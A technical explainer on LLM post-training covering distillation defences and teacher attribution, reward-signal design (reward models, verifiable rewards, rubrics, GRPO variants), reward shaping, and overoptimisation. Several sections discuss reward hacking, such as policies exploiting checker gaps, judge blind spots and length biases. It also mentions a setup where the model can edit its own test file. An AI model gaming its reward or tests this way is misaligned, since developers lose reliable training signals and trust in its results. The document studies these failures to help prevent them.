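The students had at most 3 billion parameters and were trained only by SFT. The defence harmed stronger students more, which is encouraging, but nobody tested whether reinforcement learning afterwards would repair the damage. That test is important because the accused companies all use reinforcement learning.

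Defenses against distillation can also harm honest customers. The three agencies recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that providers may route suspects to weaker models without telling them. A customer wrongly suspected would get worse service and not know why.

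### Identifying a student's teacher

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small 2019 model, on text from five open models, then tried to identify each copy's teacher from the copy's writing. Obvious approaches, such as choosing the model whose text was most similar to the student's or the model that best predicted the student's text, didn't reliably identify the teacher.

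Grammatical patterns worked better. The researchers labelled each word by its part of speech, so that "the old model failed" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, verb. They took the 50 most common four-label patterns in the teachers' text and trained a simple classifier to recognise each teacher from them. On the students' text, the classifier identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time across seven datasets, where guessing would give 20%. (The paper's running text gives slightly different figures for some datasets.) Short word sequences worked nearly as well, at 44% to 68%.

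That is a real signal but poor evidence for an accusation. The method assumes that the teacher is one of a known handful, and further training or a mixture of teachers could blur the patterns. A more recent comparison has the same weakness: Kimi K3's output resembles the hidden reasoning of some closed models, but the researchers behind it told readers that it can't establish distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*

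A provider can get much stronger evidence by planting a mark in its text in advance. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues put a secret association between a trigger and a target phrase into 10% of the teacher's reasoning, then questioned the students about the trigger. With 20 questions, they detected 99% to 100% of the students that had trained on the marked text and wrongly flagged at most 2% of those that had not. Attempts to remove the mark lowered the students' accuracy, and the mark remained detectable. However, a provider can only use this method to detect distillation after the student has been trained.

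### Will defences deter anyone?

*Countering Model Distillation* (2026), published by the American policy institute RAND six days before the agencies' advisory, argues that technical measures alone probably won't stop unauthorized distillation. Even measures that made distillation significantly more expensive, or the resulting models substantially worse, would be unlikely to change the incentives behind it. The paper suggests that broader policy tools may be needed.

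Anthropic found that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. Lambert points out that a lab short of chips can also use a rival's model as extra computing power, paying as it goes. Such a lab would still benefit from the model's text unless a defence made that text nearly worthless.

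Commentators agree less on which policies to add. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, calls for sanctions and for putting the companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to them. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) prefers measures that also help against other threats, such as sharing intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse. Lambert thinks distillation is almost impossible to block completely while companies sell API access to their best models, and he doesn't expect any leading lab to stop selling it soon.

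## How is a reward signal built?

A developer who has no suitable teacher can score the model's own responses and train it to score higher. The score can come from people's comparisons, an answer key, a set of tests or another model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats all of these as lossy compression, because each reduces everything a person might value in a response to a single number.

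### Reward models and AI feedback

People usually find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to give consistent marks out of ten. So the developer collects pairs of responses to the same prompt, asks people to choose between them, and trains a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model is typically a language model with an added output for one score, $r$. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking competitors from the results of their matches, converts two scores into the probability that people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$:

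$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises $-\log P$, where $P$ is the predicted probability of the choice people made. Ye and colleagues used the same loss for their discriminator. If the preferred response scores 2 and the other scores 1, $P$ is 0.73.

Only differences between scores for the same prompt matter in this formula. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt would leave every prediction unchanged, so comparing a 3 on one prompt with a 5 on another doesn't show which answer is better. A single number also hides disagreement between people. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting scores differ by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and a policy that only maximises the score will write A every time.

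Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses reward models for qualities such as helpfulness and tone, where no answer key exists. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses the same mathematics but replaces the human raters with a judge, a language model prompted to compare responses. The developer writes principles, such as that the response should not help anyone commit a crime, and the judge picks the response that follows them better. Anthropic called its 2022 version constitutional AI. Labels become much cheaper, but Wang and colleagues point out that the reward then approximates another model's representation of human values and inherits its gaps.

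### Answer keys and test suites

For mathematics and code, a program can often replace the reward model. It extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference, or runs the model's code against a set of tests:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the response passes the check} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, trace the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to the Tulu 3 project and credit DeepSeek-R1 with making the method popular. Most open reasoning models now rely on it. When fixed rules are too strict about wording, developers sometimes use a language model to compare the response with the reference answer.

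A program that compares answers as text can reject a correct one, since "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number written differently. *DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on an open training system, describes using a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer was an integer. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new problem asked for a + b + c. An answer of (3 + √5)/2 becomes 10, which a program can easily read. This makes the check slightly weaker, because a student that wrongly arrives at (2 + √7)/1 also gets 10.

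### Rubrics and step scores

Medical advice has no answer key, but an expert can list what a good reply should contain. A rubric gives each criterion a weight, and a judge decides whether the response meets it. Yang, Guo and colleagues note in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) that researchers first used such lists to evaluate models and only later to train them. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) use in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, desirable properties have positive weights and undesirable ones negative weights:

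$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion $k$ holds and 0 if not. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for listing warning signs, 3 for advising a visit to a doctor, 1 for clear language, and −3 for recommending an unsafe dose. A response that lists the signs clearly and recommends no unsafe dose, but does not advise seeing a doctor, scores (5 + 1 + 3)/12, or 0.75. An empty response scores 3/12, or 0.25, because it avoids the unsafe dose.

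All of these methods normally give one score per response. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning instead. People can label the steps, or the developer can have a model continue the solution several times from each step and record how often it reaches the right answer. For mathematics written in Lean, the program that checks the formal proofs can also supply the scores. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a signal that stays positive while a proof is free of errors and drops at the first mistake.

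### From a score to an update

A score becomes useful once the training software turns it into an advantage. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward and uses its prediction as the baseline. DeepSeek removed that network in 2024 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each response's reward with the rest of the group:

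$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Every token in response $i$ gets the advantage $A_i$. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages independent of the reward scale. If a right answer earns 1, the advantages are the same whether a wrong answer earns 0 or, as in *DAPO*, −1.

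If two of eight responses in a group are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If the checker wrongly accepts a third response, the mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.484.

| Responses | Advantage with a perfect checker | Advantage after one wrong acceptance |
|---|---|---|
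| Two correct | +1.73 | +1.29 |
| One wrong, which the checker accepts by mistake | −0.58 | +1.29 |
| Five other wrong ones | −0.58 | −0.77 |

The mistake makes the wrong response just as attractive as the correct ones and weakens the push towards those. If none of the eight responses had been correct, the accepted one would have stood alone and received +2.65. GRPO therefore pushes hardest towards a checker's mistake on problems that the model cannot solve. (These figures divide by eight when averaging the squared differences. As *OR Else* (2026) notes, the estimate depends on this convention, and software that divides by seven gets +1.62 and −0.54 in the first case.)

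According to Lambert's textbook, when each step of a response is scored, GRPO normalises the step rewards and gives each token the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step to the end of the response. If three steps have normalised rewards of +0.6, +0.6 and −1.2, tokens in the first step get 0, tokens in the second get −0.6, and tokens in the third get −1.2. The second step gets a negative value, even though it was sound, because a mistake followed it.

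Developers often take several updates from one batch of responses to save compute. The policy changes slightly with each update, so GRPO, like PPO, multiplies the advantage by the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. It stops rewarding further change once the ratio leaves a fixed range, usually 0.8 to 1.2. *DAPO* points out that the upper limit is much tighter for rare tokens. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one with probability 0.9 can rise to 1. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 1.28, which kept the model's responses more varied.

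### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group has shown nothing about which way to move. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, make this exact for right-or-wrong rewards. If $k$ of $G$ responses are correct, the first update from the prompt is

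$$g = \sigma_R\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma_R = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ is the average gradient of the correct responses' log-probabilities, $\bar{s}_-$ is the same for the wrong ones, and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The difference between the averages gives the direction, and the disagreement within the group gives the strength.

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts is uniform (all successes or all failures) with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At a success rate of 5%, two-thirds of groups of eight are uniform. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had tried 64 times each. With groups of eight, 44% of groups would be uniform and give the model nothing to learn from. Groups of 64 would reduce this to 17%, but 11% of the problems had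 no successes or no failures in the 64 recorded attempts, so larger groups would help little with those.

*DAPO* addresses this problem by sampling until the batch contains only mixed groups. This added 8 points on AIME 2024, the largest gain of any change its developers made. However, the method requires more responses, 3.5 times as many in a simulation by Bay and Yearick.

Rubrics and reward models give many possible scores, so groups in which every response scores the same are less common, but dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies small differences when the scores are close. Suppose seven responses score 0.80 and one scores 0.81. The eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only correct answer in the group, although the difference may only reflect the judge's inconsistency.

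### What the two divisions distort

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified two biases in GRPO. Its remedy, "GRPO Done Right" or Dr. GRPO, simply leaves out two divisions.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each problem counts. A lopsided group has a small standard deviation, so its advantages grow. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes GRPO as loudest about prompts that are almost decided. That is true of the one response that differs from the rest, but not of the prompt as a whole, as Bay and Yearick's formula shows for groups of eight:

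| Correct responses | Advantage of each correct one | Strength of GRPO's update | Strength without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, the update is strongest when half the responses in a group are correct. When one response in a group of eight is correct, the update has 66% of that strength under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In effect, Dr. GRPO maximises the average success rate $p$, while GRPO with large groups maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which gives more weight to progress on problems the model almost always fails or almost always solves.

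Whether this is a fault depends on the goal. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the success rate on the hardest quarter of the problems reached 99% under GRPO and 88% under Dr. GRPO. Unlike in a language model, however, learning on one problem could not help or harm another, because each problem had its own single adjustable number.

GRPO also divides by length, averaging the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses. Each token in a wrong response of 5,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong response of 500 tokens, so the model learns to make its wrong responses longer. Among correct responses, the bias favours short ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found the same division in all five open-source PPO programs it examined, though PPO's own formula doesn't include it.

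Dr. GRPO instead divides by a constant, such as the maximum length. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO's responses kept getting longer after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter without lowering accuracy. So the bias may have caused part of the growth in response length that many people took as a sign of deeper reasoning.

*DAPO* keeps the division by the standard deviation but divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that every token counts equally. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives an example in which a group contains 17 tokens in total. Each token in a five-token response gets a weight of 1/5 under GRPO, 1/17 under *DAPO*'s rule and 1 with no length division.

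The table shows the results as *DAPO* added its changes to GRPO one after another, using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning run on the same model had scored 47.

| Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + higher upper limit on probability ratios | 38 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
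| + only mixed groups | 50 |

Each gain depends on the changes already in place, so the table doesn't show what any one change would achieve alone. Because the reward for a right answer was the same throughout, the gains show how much the accounting matters.

### Terms around the main score

The main score often leaves out things developers care about, so they usually add more terms to the reward. One such term, the format reward, scores the model higher for putting its answer where the checker can find it. It may be unnecessary, because *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) found no significant difference with or without one.

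Format penalties can also outweigh differences in the main score. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025), which trains models for social interaction, gives a response −2 if its format is wrong and a score between 0 and 1 otherwise. In a GRPO group with four responses at 0.5 and four at 0.9, the advantages are −1 and +1. If one of the weaker responses breaks the format and drops to −2, the advantage of the other three weak ones rises to +0.12, so training now encourages them, and the advantage of the strong ones falls to +0.56.

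Length penalties keep responses from growing without limit. *DAPO*'s version starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches its full size at 20,480, where generation stops:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le 16{,}384 \\ \dfrac{16{,}384 - |y|}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < |y| \le 20{,}480 \\ -1 & |y| > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

A correct response of 18,432 tokens loses half a point for length and scores 0.5, still well above the −1 for a short wrong one. Before adding this length penalty, the developers tried ignoring responses that were cut off at the length limit, because penalizing them can punish sound reasoning just for being long. Gupta and Joshi cite later work in which ignoring these responses helped when the limit was short but not when it was long.

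Other designs vary the length target. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes one that gives a bonus to correct responses below a length threshold and adjusts the threshold to the difficulty of the problem. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) ties the length reward to the model's current success rate, to encourage longer reasoning on problems it still fails and shorter reasoning on those it has mastered. The reward then changes as the model learns, so the updates no longer follow the gradient of any fixed reward.

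### Weights between several goals

The simplest way to combine goals is a weighted sum, but *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* warns that too large a weight on a secondary goal can displace the main one. Suppose a correct answer gets 1 point and brevity adds up to 2. A wrong answer that gets 1.8 for brevity then beats a correct one that gets 0.2 for brevity and totals 1.2. Multiplying the terms, as *Adaptive Social Learning* does with its answer and length scores, avoids this because an answer score of zero makes the total zero at any length. Giving the brevity bonus only to correct answers has the same effect.

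Under GRPO, a reward term with a small weight can still have a large effect. If all eight responses in a group are correct and four of them earn an extra 0.01 for brevity, the advantages are +1 and −1, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the weight. The group then trains the model on brevity alone. This will happen more often as the model gets more of its training problems right.

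Adding the rewards before normalising them also loses information. A correct response in the wrong format and a wrong response in the right format may both total 1 point, and GRPO then treats them alike. Yang and colleagues mention GDPO, which normalises each reward separately within the group before adding them. If two of eight responses are correct and four have the right format, a correct response in the wrong format gets +0.73 and a wrong response in the right format gets +0.42.

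### The KL penalty

RLHF usually includes the KL penalty described earlier, which is $\beta$ times the policy's divergence from the starting model. For a single response, the penalty is $\beta$ times the natural log of how much more likely the response has become. If a response is now ten times as likely as at the start and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.23 points. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward, while the standard version of GRPO adds it to the loss.

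The coefficient $\beta$ controls how far a reward can move the model. At the optimum, a reward difference of 1 between two responses multiplies their relative odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the starting model answers a question correctly 10% of the time and a right answer earns 1 point, the best policy under the penalty answers correctly 45% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.5 and 86% of the time when it is 0.25.

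The penalty for moving away from the starting model is there mainly because a reward model is trained on text like the starting model's and is less reliable on very different text. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that a rule-based checker removes this concern, so dropping the penalty is safe and saves the memory and compute needed to run a second model. *DAPO* also drops it, because a model learning long reasoning has to move far from where it began. The argument about rule-based checkers depends on the checker scoring unfamiliar responses correctly, and some can fail to do so. In Countdown-Code, for example, the checker is a test file that the model can edit.

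### Which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

Long before language models, researchers gave reinforcement-learning agents extra rewards for progress, a practice known as reward shaping. These rewards could teach the wrong behaviour, as in an example from Klassen's (2016) lecture slides about an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

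In a toy example, an agent loses 1 point for every move, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and earns a bonus of 3 for every move towards it. A move forward earns a net 2 points and a move back loses 1, so an agent that alternates between them forever gains 1 point each time and ends up earning more than one that reaches the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell found the way to avoid such loops in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Give every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, and make the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the change in potential:

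$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and is usually 1 for language models. Moving forward now earns 3 points and moving back loses 3, so going in a circle earns nothing extra. Over a whole episode, the intermediate potentials cancel. If the final state has zero potential, the total added reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's expected reward therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. The paper also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward can change which policy is best, unless it only rescales the original reward.

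The choice of potential affects only how fast the agent learns. A good potential estimates the future reward from each state. For a language model, that would be the chance that a partial solution ends in a right answer. The step reward is then the change in that chance, so a step that raises it from 0.3 to 0.6 gets a reward of 0.3.

### How far the theorem carries over

Most terms that developers add to language-model rewards are not changes in potential, so the theorem does not apply to them. A format reward, a length penalty or a KL penalty changes which policy is best, usually on purpose. *Length Value Model* (2026) makes this distinction for length. A direct penalty changes the goal, but a prediction of the remaining length can serve as a potential without changing it. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for the software around a language-model agent, proves that rewarding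 particular patterns of action can change the best policy. Its own reward is only the final task score.

With GRPO, even a proper potential has no effect if the shaping rewards are summed over each response. Every response in a group starts from the same prompt, so each gets the same total, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and subtracting the group mean removes it. The shaping can help only if different tokens get different amounts.

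Suppose each token gets all the shaping rewards from its own position onwards. These add up to

$$\sum_{t' \ge t}\big[\Phi(s_{t'+1}) - \Phi(s_{t'})\big] = -\Phi(s_t)$$

This number depends on the text before the token but not on the token itself, so it acts as a baseline and leaves the update's average direction unchanged. If each token gets only its own change in potential, the average direction can change. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives the example of a two-token response whose potential goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. The rewards of +1 and −1 sum to zero, but the update still makes the first token more likely and the second less likely.

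Researchers who apply the idea to language models therefore make only modest claims about it. *TACO* (2026), which rewards agents for useful tool calls, treats the theorem as a reason to think its design is sound, not as a guarantee, because it normalises rewards across a group and only estimates the potential. The study of Lean proofs takes a similar view.

Sources disagree about potentials that change during training. *Length Value Model* recommends a fixed potential because the standard guarantee does not directly apply to a changing one. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a 2012 result that extends the guarantee to changing potentials. The two can be reconciled because the cancellation works as long as the value added on entering a state is the same one subtracted on leaving it. Updating the potential only between batches is an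 easy way to ensure this.

The theorem also takes the main reward as given. If a checker accepts a wrong answer, perfect shaping will lead the model to that answer sooner.

### Coverage, cost, density and resistance to gaming

Reward sources differ in which tasks they can cover, what they cost, how often they give feedback and how easily a model can exploit them.

| Source | Tasks it covers | Main cost | Feedback | Main opening for gaming |
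|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Anything people can compare | Collecting human choices | Once per response | Style that people tend to prefer |
| AI feedback | Anything a judge can compare | Running the judge | Once per response | The judge's blind spots |
| Answer key or tests | Problems with checkable results | Writing the answers or tests | Once per response | Lucky guesses and gaps in the tests |
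| Rubric with a judge | Open-ended tasks | Writing rubrics, then judging every response | Once, with partial credit | Criteria that are easy to satisfy superficially |
| Step scores | Reasoning with distinct steps | Labelling or checking steps | Every step | Steps that only look sound |

An answer key is usually the best choice where one exists, because it costs almost nothing to apply and a response's confident tone does not affect the score. Open-ended tasks generally lack an answer key, and the alternatives require the developer to pay for accuracy on every response. Mahmoud and colleagues compared judge models with a panel of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

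Grading becomes expensive because training needs so many grades. *DAPO* samples 8,192 responses for each batch, before any extra sampling. If a judge reads 3,000 tokens and writes 500 for each response, grading 600 such batches at the prices Yang and colleagues list would cost about $3,700 with GPT-4o-mini and $81,000 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They trained with GPT-4o-mini and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for periodic checks.

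Scoring a model more frequently can show where it went wrong, but it also makes the reward easier to game. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every added component gives the policy something new to exploit. Lean comes closest to combining frequent feedback with reliable checking, but it can only check mathematics that someone has translated into its formal language.

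## Why does optimising harder against a reward stop helping?

Any reward is a proxy, a score that training can optimise in place of the quality the designer wants. That quality is called the true reward, and usually nobody can compute it. Early in training, the two tend to rise together. Later, the true reward often levels off and then falls while the proxy keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

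### Selecting on a noisy score

The simplest way to optimise against a score is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the software keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both following bell curves centred on zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected true reward of a response whose proxy score is $s$:

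$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the errors vary as much as the quality does, error makes up half of a high score on average. With a standard deviation of 1 for each, the best of 16 responses has an average proxy score of 2.50 and an average true reward of 1.25. Choosing the best of 1,000 raises these averages to 4.58 and 2.29, so the error grows along with the quality.

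Noise of this kind makes the score too optimistic, but it never makes the true reward fall. For the true reward to fall, the errors must be rare and large. Suppose the proxy is exact for almost every response but adds 10 points to one in 1,000, whatever its quality. The highest-scoring of 10 responses then has an average true reward of 1.52, which rises to 2.27 for 100 responses but drops to 1.37 for 1,000, because 1,000 responses usually include at least one with the 10-point bonus, and that response is selected.

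Reward models can give the wrong scores to text unlike their training data. In Gao and colleagues' example, longer answers are always better within the training data, so the reward model learns to reward length. Optimisation then pushes the policy towards answers so long that extra length no longer makes them better.

### Can a simpler reward be safe?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when a designer can leave details out of the reward without creating any conflict with the true one. They call two rewards hackable if, for some pair of policies, one reward is higher under the first policy and the other is higher under the second. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable, and raising one can never lower the other.

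Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone gets more proxy reward but less true reward than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. Any increase in proxy reward adds at least 1 point of true reward, and leaving out the kitchen loses at most 1 point, so the total true reward can't fall.

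This safety disappears once the robot can act randomly. Suppose policy A always cleans only the attic, while policy B always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. A earns more proxy reward than B (1 versus 0.9) but less true reward (1 versus 1.9).

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If a set of policies leaves room to vary every probability slightly, two rewards are unhackable (raising one never lowers the other) only when one is the same for every policy or both rank all the policies in the same order. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, so each reward that varies between policies rises fastest in one direction. Unless the two directions are the same, some small change to the policy raises one reward and lowers the other.

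Considering only policies that are nearly optimal, or nearly deterministic, doesn't avoid the result, because policies in those sets can still change in small steps. Considering only a finite set of policies would avoid it, but a language model's probabilities vary continuously. Potential-based shaping is also safe, because it doesn't change the ranking of policies, but a reward isn't guaranteed to be safe just because it is simpler than the true one. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers have to prevent hacking by limiting which policies training can reach or how much they optimise.

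The theorem shows only that a conflict exists somewhere, though, not that training will find it. The definition also counts harmless conflicts, where a policy has a low proxy reward but a high true one. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward would ignore a solution to climate change, but the robot is unlikely to find one. Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier study in which optimising deliberately imperfect rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings.

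### A gold model in place of people

Measuring overoptimisation directly would require people to judge the policy's responses throughout training, which is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy. They could then measure the true reward, as the gold model defined it, at any point during optimisation.

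The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues measured that distance as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, and fitted one curve to best-of-n sampling and another to reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

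Here $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ the strength of the decline, with separate values for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL. This curve can't be right very close to zero, where its slope becomes infinite.

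The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

Larger proxy models had smaller values of $\beta$, so the gold score fell more slowly. More comparisons also helped once there were at least about 2,000; with fewer, the reward models did little better than chance. Using four times as much new data improved the results, but repeating the same data four times did not. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

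Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence from the initial policy than best-of-n sampling did to reach the same gold score. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised, because a policy can change a lot in ways unrelated to the reward, and a smaller, more targeted change can affect the reward more.

In these experiments, the KL penalty that developers often use to prevent overoptimisation left the gold score about the same at any given distance from the starting model. It only made the policy settle sooner, much as ending the run early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. Stopping early still helps if developers know when the gold score peaks, which in practice requires a measure of quality other than the proxy.

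Collecting new labels during training should help more. If the developer trains a new reward model in each of $k$ rounds, and each round covers an equal part of the distance, the fitted curve implies an extra gain of

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. It reduces the damage from moving into unfamiliar text, but ordinary noise in the scores remains.

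The gold model is also only a substitute for people. Labellers sometimes choose a response that merely looks better, so their labels can differ from what people want, and these experiments leave out that difference. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

### Methods without a separate reward model

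Training without a separate reward model may not avoid the problem. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the policy on stored pairs of responses and, like Direct-OPD, treats a log-ratio between two policies as a reward. It puts the policy's log-ratio to the starting model into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of a reward model's score, so the policy acts as its own reward model.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with seven strengths of the KL constraint, and GPT-4 judged whether each model's summaries beat human-written ones. The win rate rose and then fell as the models moved further from the starting model. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning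 fitted the results well, though a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well.

With loose constraints, the models did best only a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data, then got worse. Larger models were less prone to this decline, and the largest model trained with IPO showed almost none. Correcting for summary length did not remove the problem, so training also exploited other weaknesses.

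The loss depends only on how far apart the policy puts the two stored responses. It barely constrains how the policy distributes probability among all other responses, so a policy can reach a low loss and still write worse summaries. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between summary quality and how accurately the policy's implied reward predicted people's preferences, so a developer tracking that accuracy would not notice when quality peaked and started to fall.

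### What more preference data buys

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one in September 2026. If training uses $M$ comparisons and lets the policy diverge from its starting point by at most $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

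The formula comes from a simplified setting with a large pool of possible responses. Each response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For any given prompt, a random fraction $p$ of the pool is suitable as answers. The starting policy chooses among the suitable responses without regard to their rewards.

The divergence sets one limit. A standard inequality from information theory shows that, for any positive number $t$, the gain is at most

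$$\frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This is smallest when $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-n sampling also starts out proportional to $\sqrt{K}$.

The amount of comparison data also limits how much optimisation can help. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which on average at most $2pM$ suit a given prompt. The policy has learned nothing about other responses, so it can do no better than choose the best of these suitable ones. The expected maximum of $m$ draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ grows only about as fast as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$.

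With $\sigma = 1$, $p = 0.01$ and $M = 100{,}000$, $\log(1+2pM)$ is about 7.6. The bound rises with the divergence $K$ until $K$ reaches 7.6, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 5,400 responses. Beyond that, it stays at 3.9. Ten times as many comparisons raise the bound only to 4.45 and justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence, so the divergence budget should grow with the logarithm of the data.

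The bound explains why gains stop but not why they reverse. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable proxy can come within a constant factor of the bound. That proxy gives each response its average true reward given all the comparisons, so in their model optimising it harder never lowers the expected true reward. Real reward models fall short of this ideal, and optimising past the useful divergence gives their errors more scope to lower the true reward.

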